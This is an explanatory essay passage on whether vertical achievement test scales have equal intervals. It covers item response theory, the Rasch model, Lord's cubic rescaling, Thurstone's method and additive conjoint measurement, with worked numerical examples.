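# Do vertical achievement scales have equal intervals?

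## What is a vertical scale, and what would equal units mean?

A vertical scale is a single score scale for tests of different difficulty that pupils take in different grades. A third grader and an eighth grader take different mathematics tests, but both receive scores on the same scale, and subtracting a child's score in one year from the score in the next gives a gain in points. Researchers and school systems in the United States use these gains to describe how much children have learned, and sometimes to judge their teachers. Psychometricians, who study the theory of testing, have disagreed since at least the 1980s about whether a point near the bottom of the scale represents the same amount of growth as a point near the top.

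Raw scores cannot show growth across grades. Suppose a pupil answers 20 of 30 questions correctly on the third-grade test and 20 of 30 on the fourth-grade test a year later. The second test is harder, so the pupil has probably learned something, but the raw score is the same. Interest in a common scale across grades, called a vertical scale, rose after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required yearly reading and mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8. The law did not require a vertical scale, but as Tong and Kolen explain in their teaching module *Scaling* (2010), a good one would let a school report that one pupil gained more than another between third and fourth grade, or that a pupil grew more from third to fourth grade than from seventh to eighth.

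In *Using Learning Progressions to Design Vertical Scales that Support Coherent Inferences*, Briggs and Peck (2015) write that parents and teachers want to know "how much and of what?" They cite a review that found that 21 of the 50 states had vertical scales for grades 3 to 8 in 2009. The review found no evidence that those states used the scales to report growth in points, and Briggs and Peck suspect that many states did not trust what the scales implied.

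Testing companies have claimed equal units more openly. NWEA, an American testing organisation, publishes MAP Growth, a computer test that adapts its questions to the pupil and reports scores from kindergarten to the end of high school on a scale of about 100 to 350. In the *MAP Growth Technical Report for 2024–2025* (2026), NWEA describes equal-interval units as central to measuring growth by subtracting one score from another. Its explainer for teachers, *How the MAP Growth RIT scale offers valuable insights into student growth*, compares the scale to a ruler and says the learning between 150 and 151 is equal to the learning between 250 and 251.

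The claim that a vertical scale has equal units is a strong one, and a good deal of research relies on it. In *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, the economist Dale Ballou (2009) argues that the usual methods of judging schools and teachers by their pupils' gains require the step from 15 to 20 to represent the same gain as the step from 25 to 30. Otherwise, he argues, the truth of the conclusions depends on arbitrary decisions about scaling.

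### How the tests join up

Most vertical scales rely on questions that appear in more than one grade. Briggs gives a simple example in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, a software tutorial. Third graders answer questions 1 to 20, fourth graders 11 to 30, fifth graders 21 to 40 and sixth graders 31 to 50, so each pair of neighbouring grades shares ten questions. If fourth graders do better than third graders on the shared ten, the difference must lie in the pupils, because the questions are the same. The size of that difference sets the distance between the two grades, and adding up the distances places all four grades on one line. The measured distances depend on which questions are shared. Student, Briggs and Davis found in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (2025), using mathematics results from grades 3 to 7, that growth from grade to grade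 looked much larger when the shared questions came from the upper grade's test than when they came from the lower grade's.

### The model behind the scores

Most test makers use item response theory (IRT) to turn answers into positions on the line. IRT is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from a person's ability and the properties of the item, or test question. "Ability" here means achievement, the pupil's command of the material, not innate talent.

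The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

P is the probability that a particular pupil answers a particular question correctly. θ (theta) is the pupil's ability, δ (delta) is the question's difficulty, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower.

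The same model looks simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is just θ − δ:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ

So one more unit of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds of success on any question by about 2.7. In his tutorial, Briggs simulated answers from pupils whose average ability rose by 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4 logits from one grade to the next. Linking the grades through shared questions recovered steps of 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. The linking procedure therefore works when the answers are generated from the model, but real children's answers may not fit the model.

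In the Rasch model questions differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, α (alpha), which sets how sharply the chance of success rises around the question's location:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ)))

With α = 2, a pupil one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of success instead of 73%, and a pupil one unit below has 12% instead of 27%. The three-parameter model also allows for guessing:

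P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ)))

Here c is the chance that a pupil who knows nothing answers correctly. On a multiple-choice question with four options, c might be 0.25, and a pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty would then succeed 62.5% of the time. In all three models, the formula that turns ability and question properties into a probability is called the response function. Test makers choose its form, and a computer then searches for the values of θ, δ and the other parameters that best fit the pupils' answers.

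IRT was an advance on counting correct answers. A pupil's estimated ability does not depend on who else took the test, or on how hard the test was, as long as the pupil gets some questions right and some wrong. Ballou lists equal units as another advantage, though psychometricians disagree about whether IRT scores have them.

The claim comes from the formulas. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, because the gaps stay the same. Halving every ability and difficulty while doubling every discrimination also leaves every probability the same. So once the response function is fixed, only the zero and the size of the unit are free choices. But as the psychometrician Frederic Lord pointed out in 1975, anyone who stretches the ability scale unevenly can make an offsetting change to the function and fit the answers exactly as well.

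### Kinds of scale

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent most of the 1930s debating whether human sensation can be measured, and ended up disagreeing about what "measurement" means. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how far their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

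| Type of scale | Changes that do no harm | Example from Stevens |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any swap of labels, so long as different things keep different labels | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Any increasing transformation, which keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Affine transformations, a + bx with b above zero | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplication by a positive constant | Length, weight |

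On an interval scale, equal score differences stand for equal differences in the attribute, and only the zero and the unit are conventional. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales. Warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius and then from 20 to 30 involves two equal steps. In Fahrenheit the same readings are 50, 68 and 86, and the steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each. The ratios change, because 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so "twice as hot" depends on where each scale puts its zero. A vertical scale could therefore have equal intervals even if no one knew what zero achievement in mathematics would be.

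On an ordinal scale only the order of the scores carries information. An increasing transformation may stretch one part of such a scale and compress another, and the new numbers are as good as the old. Scores that seem perfectly ordinary can therefore give opposite answers about growth. Take two pupils, Ana and Ben, and square all their scores:

| | Start | End | Gain | Start, squared | End, squared | Gain in squared scores |
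|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| Ben | 30 | 38 | 8 | 900 | 1,444 | 544 |

Ana gained more on the original scores, but Ben gained far more than she did on the squared scores. Squaring did not change their ranks, since Ben is ahead of Ana at the start and at the end on both versions, and both pupils improved on both. An affine transformation could never change which gain is larger. Doubling every score and adding 5, for example, makes the gains 20 and 16, in the same proportion as before. A power lower than 2 can also reverse the gains. Raising each score to the power of 1.27 makes them practically equal, and any higher power makes Ben's larger.

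Some comparisons of growth hold under every increasing transformation. If Carla also starts at 10 but finishes at 25, her gain is always larger than Ana's, because it includes the whole interval Ana covered. But when one pupil both starts and finishes ahead of the other, as Ben does, an increasing transformation can make either pupil's gain the larger.

Under Stevens's test, a scale is not an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after someone squares or cubes its values. Ballou objects that this test is empty until someone specifies which information the numbers must preserve. If only the ranking matters, squaring the scores loses nothing. To say that squaring loses something, one has to name a fact about pupils and questions, beyond their order, that the original spacing records.

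### Equal in what sense?

There are two questions here, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from answering one and taking the other as settled.

- Are the intervals equal in some defined sense?
- Is that sense what people mean by "amount learned"?

The Rasch model defines two gains as equal when they add the same amount to the log-odds of success on any one question. For example, if a pupil's ability rises from 0 to 1, the chance of success rises from 50% to 73% on a question of difficulty 0, and from about 5% to about 12% on a much harder question of difficulty 3. The gains are 23 and 7 percentage points, but the odds grow by the same factor in both cases. Whether real answers are regular enough to justify this definition is an empirical question, and the theory of additive conjoint measurement sets out what evidence would be needed.

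Even if the evidence were favourable, it would still be an open question whether equal steps in log-odds are equal amounts of learning. Ballou illustrates this with a firm that rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and knows only the daily output of each pairing. A measurement theorist uses the pattern of outputs to construct an interval scale of worker productivity. An engineer with a stopwatch then discovers that output depends only on the share of time the worker is paying attention multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. The engineer proposes attention time as the natural measure of productivity. The theorist's scale turns out to be the logarithm of the engineer's.

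The two scales can give different answers about who has improved more. Suppose one worker's attention rises from 40% to 50% of the day, and another's from 80% to 92%. The second worker improved more by the stopwatch, gaining 12 percentage points against 10. The first improved more on the logarithmic scale, because output on any machine rises by 25% for the first worker and by only 15% for the second. Neither expert is mistaken, since each has an interval scale of a real property. The firm must decide which property it cares about.

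Under the Rasch model, going from a 10% to a 90% chance of answering a question correctly takes the same increase in ability (about 4.4 logits) whether the question is very easy or very hard. Ballou tried this idea on 108 faculty members and graduate students in his department at Vanderbilt University's school of education. He took two sets of seven mathematics questions from NWEA's published examples. The easy set involved simple addition, subtraction and charts, while the hard set involved skills such as factoring polynomials, solving equations and solid geometry. He asked them to suppose that student A can answer two of the easy questions and student B two of the hard ones, and to say which student must learn more mathematics to answer all seven in their set.

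According to the model, both students need the same increase, but only 15 of the 108 respondents said so. Another 47 chose student B, 13 chose student A, and 33 called the answer indeterminate. Ballou did not present this as a scientific survey, and some respondents told him they had translated "more mathematics" into something easier to count, such as study time. That translation is reasonable, and it suggests that people ordinarily judge an amount of learning by the hours of teaching involved or by what a skill makes possible later. IRT uses neither. The survey shows a gap between what "equal" means in the model and what educated readers take it to mean, but it cannot show that the Rasch scale has unequal intervals.

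Even if nobody doubted the units, equal gains could mean different things. The Center for Assessment's *Student Growth Measures for Accountability* gives the example of a runner who cuts two minutes from the time for a mile. The amount of time is the same for any runner, but the improvement means something quite different for a beginner who needs ten minutes than for a runner who needs six.

It is also unclear what a general mathematics scale measures, because the content changes from grade to grade. In the Common Core, the mathematics standards that many American states adopted, geometry is the only content area that runs through all of grades 3 to 8. Fractions stop being a separate heading after grade 5, when ratios and expressions come in. Briggs and Peck doubt that "mathematics" is a single thing of which a pupil can have more or less, and they would rather build scales for narrower skills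 that develop over several years, such as reasoning about proportions. If they are right, we may not be able to use a general mathematics scale to judge whether a child learned as much from grade 5 to 6 as from grade 4 to 5, however regular the data.

NWEA's comparison with a ruler conflates the two questions. The technical report bases the claim of equal intervals on a property of the Rasch model. The explainer for teachers restates this as a claim about amounts of learning, but that claim needs a separate argument.

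### Which uses need equal units

A school can use the order of scores alone to tell whether a child scored higher this year than last, whether the score meets a proficiency standard, and where the child ranks. Medians and percentiles also depend only on order, so stretching parts of the scale doesn't change which pupil is at each percentile.

Which of two groups has the higher average can depend on how the scale is spaced. Suppose three pupils in one class all score 20, and three in another score 5, 18 and 34. The first class has the higher average, 20 against 19. Squaring the scores keeps them in the same order but gives the second class the higher average, about 502 against 400. The first class has the higher median both before and after squaring. NWEA therefore appeals to equal intervals in *6 commonly used MAP Growth terms worth knowing* when it tells teachers that they can add scores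 together to get accurate class and school averages. Stevens conceded that psychologists often got useful results from averaging ordinal scores, but warned that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

Averaging gains requires equal units for the same reason. So does comparing gains between groups that start at different levels, such as richer and poorer pupils, or the classes of two teachers. This includes comparing growth between grades, because seventh graders start far above third graders.

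Claims that growth is speeding up or slowing down depend most directly on the spacing of scores. A pupil who scores 10, 16 and 21 in successive years gains 6 points and then 5, so growth appears to slow down. Squaring the scores keeps their order but changes them to 100, 256 and 441. The gains are then 156 and 185, so growth appears to speed up. The order of the scores shows only that the pupil improved each year.

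One popular way to avoid the problem is to compare students with each other instead of measuring how much they learned. A student growth percentile compares a child's current score with those of other children who had similar scores in the past, so a percentile of 75 means that the child did better than 75% of them. This requires only the order of the scores, and the Center for Assessment cites it as an example of how states can measure growth without a vertical scale. But as Briggs and Peck point out, growth percentiles of 90, 75 and 60 in grades 6, 7 and 8 don't show that a child is learning less each year. The child has slipped relative to similar pupils, who may all be learning more than before, or less. Under a purely relative measure, some teachers will be rated effective and others ineffective in any population, even one in which nobody learned anything.

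That is why Briggs and Peck consider an ordinal vertical scale inadequate. They ask why anyone would link the grades if the scores support only statements about order. Briggs had argued earlier, in *Measuring Growth With Vertical Scales* (2013), that the case for reading gains as amounts of growth depends on the assumption of equal intervals, so anyone who validates a vertical scale would seem to need a way to tell an interval scale from an ordinal one.

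## Why do many psychometricians call the units arbitrary?

Many psychometricians do not accept a model's good fit to the data as evidence that its scale has equal intervals. Even if the Rasch model, whose unit is the logit, predicts children's answers accurately, anyone can respace the scores and produce another model that fits exactly as well.

### The same predictions from a different scale

Suppose a test maker has found a response function for every question, and the curves match the pupils' answers. Write Fⱼ(θ) for the chance that a pupil of ability θ answers question j correctly. Now take any increasing transformation h and give each pupil the new score θ* = h(θ). Because h never gives two different abilities the same score, we can always work back from the new score to the old one, which is θ = h⁻¹(θ*). The new curve for each question does this first and then applies the old curve:

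F*ⱼ(θ*) = Fⱼ(h⁻¹(θ*))

A pupil who had a 73% chance of answering question j correctly still has a 73% chance. The same is true for every other pupil and question, so both models give the observed answers exactly the same probability. Any measure of fit that compares predictions with answers is therefore the same for both, and testing a million more pupils would not distinguish between them.

The Rasch model gives a simple example. Define ξ (xi) as exp(θ) and ε (epsilon) as exp(δ), where δ is the question's difficulty, and the formula becomes:

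P = ξ / (ξ + ε)

Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, writes Rasch's model so that a pupil's probability of answering a question correctly is ξ/(ξ + ε), where ξ is the pupil's ability and ε is the question's difficulty.

A third version scores each pupil by π, the chance of correctly answering a reference question of difficulty 0. The Rasch formula then becomes P = π / (π + ε(1 − π)). The table covers four yearly tests for one pupil and gives the pupil's chance of success on a question of difficulty 1. That chance is the same whichever of the three scores we use to calculate it.

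| Year | θ | ξ | π | Chance on a question of difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.95 | 88% |

The pupil gains 1 unit each year on the θ scale. On the ξ scale the yearly gains grow from 1.7 to 4.7 to 12.7, and on the π scale they shrink from 0.23 to 0.15 to 0.07. We cannot use the pupil's answers to choose between the scales, because all three models predict the same answers.

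Scientists often use simplicity to choose between equally accurate theories. It would rule out a scale with arbitrary kinks, but it gives little help in choosing between θ and ξ. The θ formula subtracts two numbers and passes the result through a logistic curve, while the ξ formula divides one number by the sum of two.

Which features of the scale seem conventional depends on how we write the model. If we keep the θ formula unchanged, we can add a constant to every ability and difficulty but cannot multiply them, so the zero is arbitrary and the unit seems fixed. If we keep the ξ formula, we can multiply but not add, so the unit is arbitrary and the zero seems fixed. Van der Linden (1993), in *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, presents a paradox of this kind and resolves it by imagining the response curves drawn on a sheet whose ability axis can be stretched or squeezed at any point.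 The pupils move along the axis, but each keeps the same chance of success on every question. Van der Linden concludes that the scale is ordinal, since we should allow every change that leaves the fit intact.

That conclusion depends on letting the curves take any shape. Someone who thinks that subtraction reflects a fact about pupils and questions will object that the stretched version loses something.

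### Lord's cubic scale

A psychometrician can have a practical reason to respace a scale. In *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, Frederic Lord (1975) examined six sets of test data and found that harder questions tended to have higher discriminations. He called this "unpleasant" and removed the pattern by changing the ability scale.

A question's curve gets flatter, and its discrimination lower, when someone stretches the part of the scale where the curve rises. To weaken the link between difficulty and discrimination, one can therefore stretch the upper part of the scale, where the hard questions are. Lord modelled how discrimination varied with difficulty and used the result to build a new scale, ω (omega). According to Ballou, the new scores were proportional to:

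−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

Lord's function always rises with θ, so it keeps pupils in the same order. But the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is about three times as long on Lord's scale as the step from −2 to −1. On the θ scale, a pupil who moves from −2 to 0 gains twice as much as one who moves from 1 to 2. On Lord's scale, the first pupil gains about 1.7 units and the second about 2.0.

The response curves are no longer logistic on the new scale, but Lord, as quoted by Ballou, saw "no firm basis for preferring the θ scale to the ω scale". The θ scale has curves of a familiar shape, while the ω scale has no correlation between difficulty and discrimination. Neither property seems a good reason to choose one scale over the other for measuring how much a pupil learned.

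### Mislevy, Zwick and Yen

Robert Mislevy concluded more generally in 1987, in another passage that Ballou quotes, that the good fit of an IRT model does not alone justify treating its scale as more than ordinal. The same pupils can produce very different distributions of raw scores on two tests, and IRT can explain both with a single set of abilities. Mislevy objected that the argument that IRT has therefore found the true spacing of those abilities "runs from model to data, not from data to model". If pupils had those abilities and questions had those curves, we would see those scores, but a test maker starts with the scores, and many combinations of abilities and curves would produce them.

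In *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, Zwick (1992) also ruled out the possibility that other evidence could justify equal intervals. Writing about the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the federal programme that tracks what American pupils know, she argued that when nobody can observe a characteristic directly, claims that its scale has equal intervals are "not testable and are therefore meaningless". This seems too strong as a general rule, because physicists measure electric charge through its effects without observing it directly. Zwick's conclusion would follow only if no pattern in pupils' answers could be evidence about the scale's spacing, and the transformation argument does not prove that.

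In 1986, Wendy Yen doubted that achievement was a single thing that a scale could measure. A child learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another day, and the meaning of groups of letters a third day. Yen asked how such different accomplishments could be a particular number of units apart on a single trait. She argued that until someone defines the trait much better, "choosing the right scale is not an option", and test users must choose a scale by other criteria.

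Yen's objection does not depend on the algebra of response curves. Briggs and Peck propose building scales for narrower skills, which is one way to address it.

### What fixes the units in practice

Scoring software produces one particular set of abilities even if fit does not determine their spacing. In IRT, the spacing comes mainly from the logistic shape of the response function, because the software places pupils and questions to suit curves of that shape. Indices of AI capability that use the same curve get their spacing the same way.

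Models use a logistic curve in large part because it is convenient. Earlier models used the normal ogive, the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a bell-shaped distribution lying below each point. Birnbaum presents the logistic curve as a close approximation that is easier to handle mathematically. With the right unit, the probabilities from the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point.

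Such a small difference in probability can still change a comparison of gains. Suppose one pupil's chance of answering a question rises from 50% to 90%, and another's rises from 90% to 99%. With a logistic curve, the gains in ability are 2.20 and 2.40 logits, so the second pupil improved more. With a normal ogive in nearly the same units, the gains are 2.18 and 1.78, so the first pupil improved more. The curves disagree because they approach 100% at different rates. A real test reduces the problem by including harder questions, on which the second pupil's chance is nearer to 50% and the two curves almost coincide. But the example shows that a curve's fit to any single question is weak evidence about spacing.

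Birnbaum explains how much of this is convention. Suppose three groups of pupils have a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of answering a particular question correctly. We can put them at −1, 0 and 1 on the ability scale, or at 1, 2 and 10, and either choice defines the curve for that question. Once we have placed the groups, their actual chances on a second question determine its curve, so the claim that this curve is also logistic could be false. Psychometricians who defend equal intervals base their case on the logistic form holding across questions, which is more than a ranking of pupils.

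Some scoring methods also assume a distribution of ability among pupils, usually a normal one. One common method combines this distribution with each pupil's answers, which pulls high and low estimates towards the average. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter of a standard handbook on educational measurement, notes that some people call scores from the two- and three-parameter models interval scales because both assumptions together leave only the zero and the unit to be chosen. This is correct, but the equal intervals then follow from the assumptions.

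### Thurstone's bell curve

Before IRT, test makers often got their units from the distribution of ability alone. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published this method in 1925, applying it to the Binet–Simon intelligence tests, which set different questions for children of different ages. He assumed that ability in each age group follows a normal distribution. The share of a group that answers a question correctly then shows how far the question's difficulty is from the group's average ability, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the group is).

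Briggs illustrates the method with simulated answers from 500 third graders and 500 fourth graders to ten shared questions. On the easiest question, 77.0% of the third graders and 85.6% of the fourth graders answered correctly, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. On the hardest, 24.8% and 35.6% did, a difference of 10.8 points. Converting the percentages with a table of the normal distribution gives nearly equal differences of 0.32 and 0.31 standard deviations. Across all ten questions, the method put the average fourth grader 0.34 standard deviations above the average third grader.

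The assumption that ability in both grades is normally distributed on one scale can be partly tested. It would be doubtful if the positions of the shared questions in one grade did not line up with their positions in the other. In Briggs's simulation they lined up almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. But this cannot show that ability itself is normally distributed. If every ability is replaced by its exponential, both grades will have a lognormal distribution, which is lopsided with a long upper tail. The same children still pass the same questions, so a psychologist who assumed lognormal ability from the start would fit the data just as well.

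Thurstone used his scale to criticise the Binet–Simon tests, whose questions he found "unduly bunched at certain ranges" and scarce at others. That criticism depends on the scale's spacing, since stretching the scale where the questions are crowded would spread them out. Ballou says that only "ad hoc assumptions" about the distribution of ability support the method's claim to equal intervals. The Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, a widely used American achievement test, nevertheless relied on Thurstone's method until 1981.

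More recently, *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) proposed a scale whose ends have a meaning. A person at the bottom has no chance of success on any question in the domain, and a person at the top is certain to succeed on all of them. This sets zero and the length of the scale, but not the spacing of the points in between. For example, squaring every score on a scale from 0 to 1 changes the spacing but leaves both ends in place. In the paper's data, a person's position also depended on the measure used. Someone with three correct answers had answered 60% of the questions correctly, but stood at 0.39 on the ability scale and at 0.23 when ranked against the other test takers.

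### Models that drop the assumed curve

Nonparametric IRT shows what we can still conclude without assuming a particular shape for the curves that relate ability to the chance of success. Its best-known version is Mokken scaling, which the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken introduced in 1971. It assumes that one ability underlies the answers, that a pupil's answers are independent of each other once we know the ability, and that the chance of success on a question never falls as ability rises. The curves can otherwise have any shape.

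These assumptions are enough to justify ranking pupils by their number of correct answers, apart from measurement error. A stricter version of the model also requires that the curves never cross, so that the questions have the same order of difficulty for every pupil. Neither version determines how far apart the pupils are, because every assumption still holds if we replace θ with exp(θ) or any other increasing transformation of θ. The chance of success still never falls as the new scale rises, and curves that did not cross before still do not cross.

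Many psychometricians take this as confirmation that the units came from the assumed shape of the curve. It is good evidence for that, but weaker evidence that the data contain no information about distance, because a method that uses only order would miss such information even if it were there.

People who want both flexible curves and a numerical scale have to get their units from somewhere else. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) uses bits, the units of information theory. The paper also gives an extreme example in which a perfect fit doesn't make θ meaningful. On a test with one mathematics question and one reading comprehension question, a model with a single θ can reproduce all four combinations of right and wrong answers perfectly, even though θ mixes two different skills.

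### The operational view

Some psychometricians reject the idea that a test could reveal the true spacing of ability. They take the operational view that "ability" is whatever a model defines it to be. On this view, if two models define ability differently, neither is closer to the real thing, and a psychometrician picks the more useful one. The scale type is then a matter of convenience.

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, contrasts this with the representational view, which holds that numbers should reflect real relations among the things we measure. For example, a longer rod should get a larger number, and when two rods laid end to end match a third, their numbers should add up to the third rod's number. Hand says that, roughly, the representational approach aims at understanding and the operational approach at prediction. A measure can predict well even when no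 one understands why it works.

Test makers thought in this practical way long before IRT. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon admitted that their scale did not strictly measure intelligence and could only rank children, but they wrote that "for the necessities of practice" this was equivalent to a measure. Lord and Melvin Novick similarly wrote in their 1968 textbook that they would at times treat scores as having equal intervals even where the theory supported at best an ordinal scale. They said the only meaningful test of doing so was whether the resulting scale was useful. Moses quotes both pairs and describes measurement theory and the construction of actual score scales as nearly separate pursuits.

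Under the operational view, even a raw score can have equal units. If the number of correct answers is only an index of performance on one particular test, each correct answer adds one point, and the points are equal by definition. But they may not represent equal amounts of mathematics learned.

Calling the units arbitrary is sensible when the scores are used for prediction. If a college can forecast its students' grades from θ, it can forecast them equally well from the respaced scale ξ by changing the formula, because respacing the scores loses no information. The college therefore has no reason to care which scale has the true units.

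Questions about growth are different because the answer can depend on the scale. Suppose one researcher uses θ and reports that children learn at a steady rate, while another uses ξ and reports that their learning speeds up. On the operational view, they do not disagree about the children, since each is describing a quantity that a model defines. But parents who ask whether their child is learning faster than before want an answer about the child, and so does a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' gains. If the choice of scale is only a convenience, we can tell them only that the pupil is improving and that the rate depends on which model we prefer.

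Assuming that ability comes in equal units would not help either, because someone using ξ could assume the same about ξ. Ballou points out that evidence can settle the dispute only on the representational view, where a scale has equal intervals because of actual relations between pupils and questions. A good fit alone does not provide that evidence, because the model fits equally well after we stretch the scale.

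## What evidence would show that intervals are equal?

On the representational view, a scale has equal intervals only if equal score differences correspond to an actual relation among pupils and questions. Anyone can check such a relation for lengths with a few rods. Achievement requires a different kind of evidence, and mathematical psychologists worked out in the 1960s what that evidence could be.

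### What the numbers have to record

*Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) divides the analysis of any measurement into two problems. The representation problem is to show that relations among the objects have the same structure as relations among the numbers. The uniqueness problem is to find which other numbers would represent the same relations equally well. The answer determines the type of scale.

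One of their examples consists of everyone now alive and the relation "was born before". We could number people so that anyone born earlier has a smaller number. Any increasing transformation of the numbers would also work, so the scale is ordinal. If we could also tell when two gaps between births were equally long, we might want equal gaps to appear as equal differences. With enough people, only affine transformations would preserve those equalities, and we would have an interval scale. The attribute is time of birth in both cases, but the scale type changes because we have recorded another relation.

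Ballou complains that Stevens never specified which information a transformation must preserve. The answer is the relations we set out to represent. To show that a vertical scale has equal intervals, then, we have to find a relation among pupils and questions that corresponds to two gaps on the scale being equally long.

### Rods end to end

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, set out exactly what this requires for length. If a ∘ b stands for rods a and b laid end to end, we want a number f for each rod such that:

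f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

Such numbers exist only if rods behave in certain ways. For example, the order in which we join them must make no difference to the total length, and adding the same rod to each of two others must not change which is longer. An experiment could show that rods don't behave this way.

Luce and Suppes call copies of one rod laid end to end a standard sequence, like the centimetre marks on a ruler. The marks are equally spaced because each is one rod length past the one before. Only the choice of rod is a matter of convention, so length has a ratio scale.

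In a 1920 passage that appears in *Fundamental Measurement*, the physicist Norman Campbell wrote that properties such as weight and length differ from those we cannot measure perfectly because they can be added physically. Nobody knows how to combine two pupils' mathematical abilities in this way. Two third graders who can each add fractions do not make one pupil who can solve equations. Campbell later sat on the British Association committee that debated whether sensation could be measured, and he thought psychology had no proper measurement and probably never would.

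Luce and Suppes agree with Campbell that measurement needs evidence from tests that could fail. They also largely agree that psychology has no operation like joining rods end to end, but they reject his assumption that only such an operation can provide that evidence.

### Ordering pairs of pupils and questions

The alternative is additive conjoint measurement, which the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964. The economist Gérard Debreu had obtained a similar result in 1960 while studying consumers' preferences. The theory applies when two factors jointly determine something we can rank. For example, the size of a reward and the delay before it arrives determine how attractive the reward is. On a test, the pupil and the question determine the chance of a correct answer.

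Here (a, p) means pupil a attempting question p, and (a, p) ≽ (b, q) means that a's chance of answering p correctly is at least as high as b's chance on q. The theory uses only this ordering, so it doesn't matter whether a chance is 60% or 70% if its place in the order is the same. Nobody observes these chances directly, because a pupil usually answers a question only once, but the conditions are easier to explain as if we knew them.

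The ordering must first satisfy independence, which some writers call single cancellation. If Dina has a better chance than Eli of answering one question correctly, she must have a better chance on every question, and if one question is harder than another for Dina, it must be harder for everyone. Without independence, we could not even rank the pupils and questions.

Two questions of equal difficulty but different discriminations can violate the requirement that questions have the same order of difficulty for every pupil. Suppose the first has a discrimination of 2 and the second a discrimination of 1. A pupil whose ability is one unit below their difficulty has a 12% chance of answering the first correctly and a 27% chance of answering the second correctly. For a pupil one unit above, the chances are 88% and 73%, so the first question is now the easier one. Ballou does not think this rules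 out an interval scale. He cites a theorem for a structure in which discrimination multiplies the sum of ability and difficulty. Ability still has equal intervals in that structure if the data meet some further conditions.

Independence lets us rank pupils and rank questions, but not measure the distances between them. Luce and Suppes point out that independence isn't enough for an additive scale, because if it were, we could turn any set of curves that never cross into parallel straight lines by stretching the axes. For most sets of curves, no stretching will do that.

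### Double cancellation

The condition that goes beyond ranking is double cancellation. For any pupils a, b and c, and any questions p, q and r:

If (a, q) ≽ (b, p) and (b, r) ≽ (c, q), then (a, r) ≽ (c, p).

In one example, pupil a is the strongest of three, b is in the middle and c is the weakest, while question p is easy, q is medium and r is hard. The first comparison then means that a's lead over b is at least as large as the step in difficulty from the easy question to the medium one. The second means that b's lead over c is at least as large as the step from medium to hard. If leads can be added together, and so can steps, a's lead over c must be at least as large as the whole step from easy to hard.

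The algebra is short. Suppose each pupil has a number φ for ability and each question a number ψ for easiness, and that the sums φ + ψ put the pairs in the right order. The two comparisons then become:

φ(a) + ψ(q) ≥ φ(b) + ψ(p)

φ(b) + ψ(r) ≥ φ(c) + ψ(q)

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling φ(b) and ψ(q) from both sides gives φ(a) + ψ(r) ≥ φ(c) + ψ(p). So any table with an additive scale must satisfy double cancellation.

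Here is a table that passes:

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| Eli | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| Dina | 50% | 27% | 12% |

Faye's chance on the medium question (80%) is higher than Eli's on the easy one (77%). Eli's chance on the hard question (31%) is higher than Dina's on the medium one (27%). Double cancellation therefore requires Faye's chance on the hard question (60%) to be at least as high as Dina's on the easy one (50%), which it is.

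The next table differs in one cell, Faye's chance on the hard question:

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | 92% | 80% | 45% |
| Eli | 77% | 55% | 31% |
| Dina | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The ranks still look fine, because Faye is the strongest pupil on every question and everyone finds the hard question hardest. But Faye now has only a 45% chance of answering the hard question correctly, while Dina has a 50% chance on the easy one. Faye's lead over Dina therefore does not make up for both steps in difficulty, even though Faye's lead over Eli makes up for one step and Eli's lead over Dina makes up for the other.

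Respacing the abilities, difficulties or chances cannot make this table additive, because that would require changing the order of the cells. Such a table would be evidence that these three pupils and three questions have no additive scale, so Zwick's claim that nobody can test for equal intervals is too strong.

Passing the double cancellation test is much weaker evidence for equal intervals than failing it is against them. Of the 42 ways to rank the nine cells of a three-by-three table without ties so that every row and column stays in order, 36 pass. A larger table is a harder test. One with five pupils and five questions contains 100 three-by-three tables to check, and it must also satisfy more complicated cancellation conditions that involve more cells.

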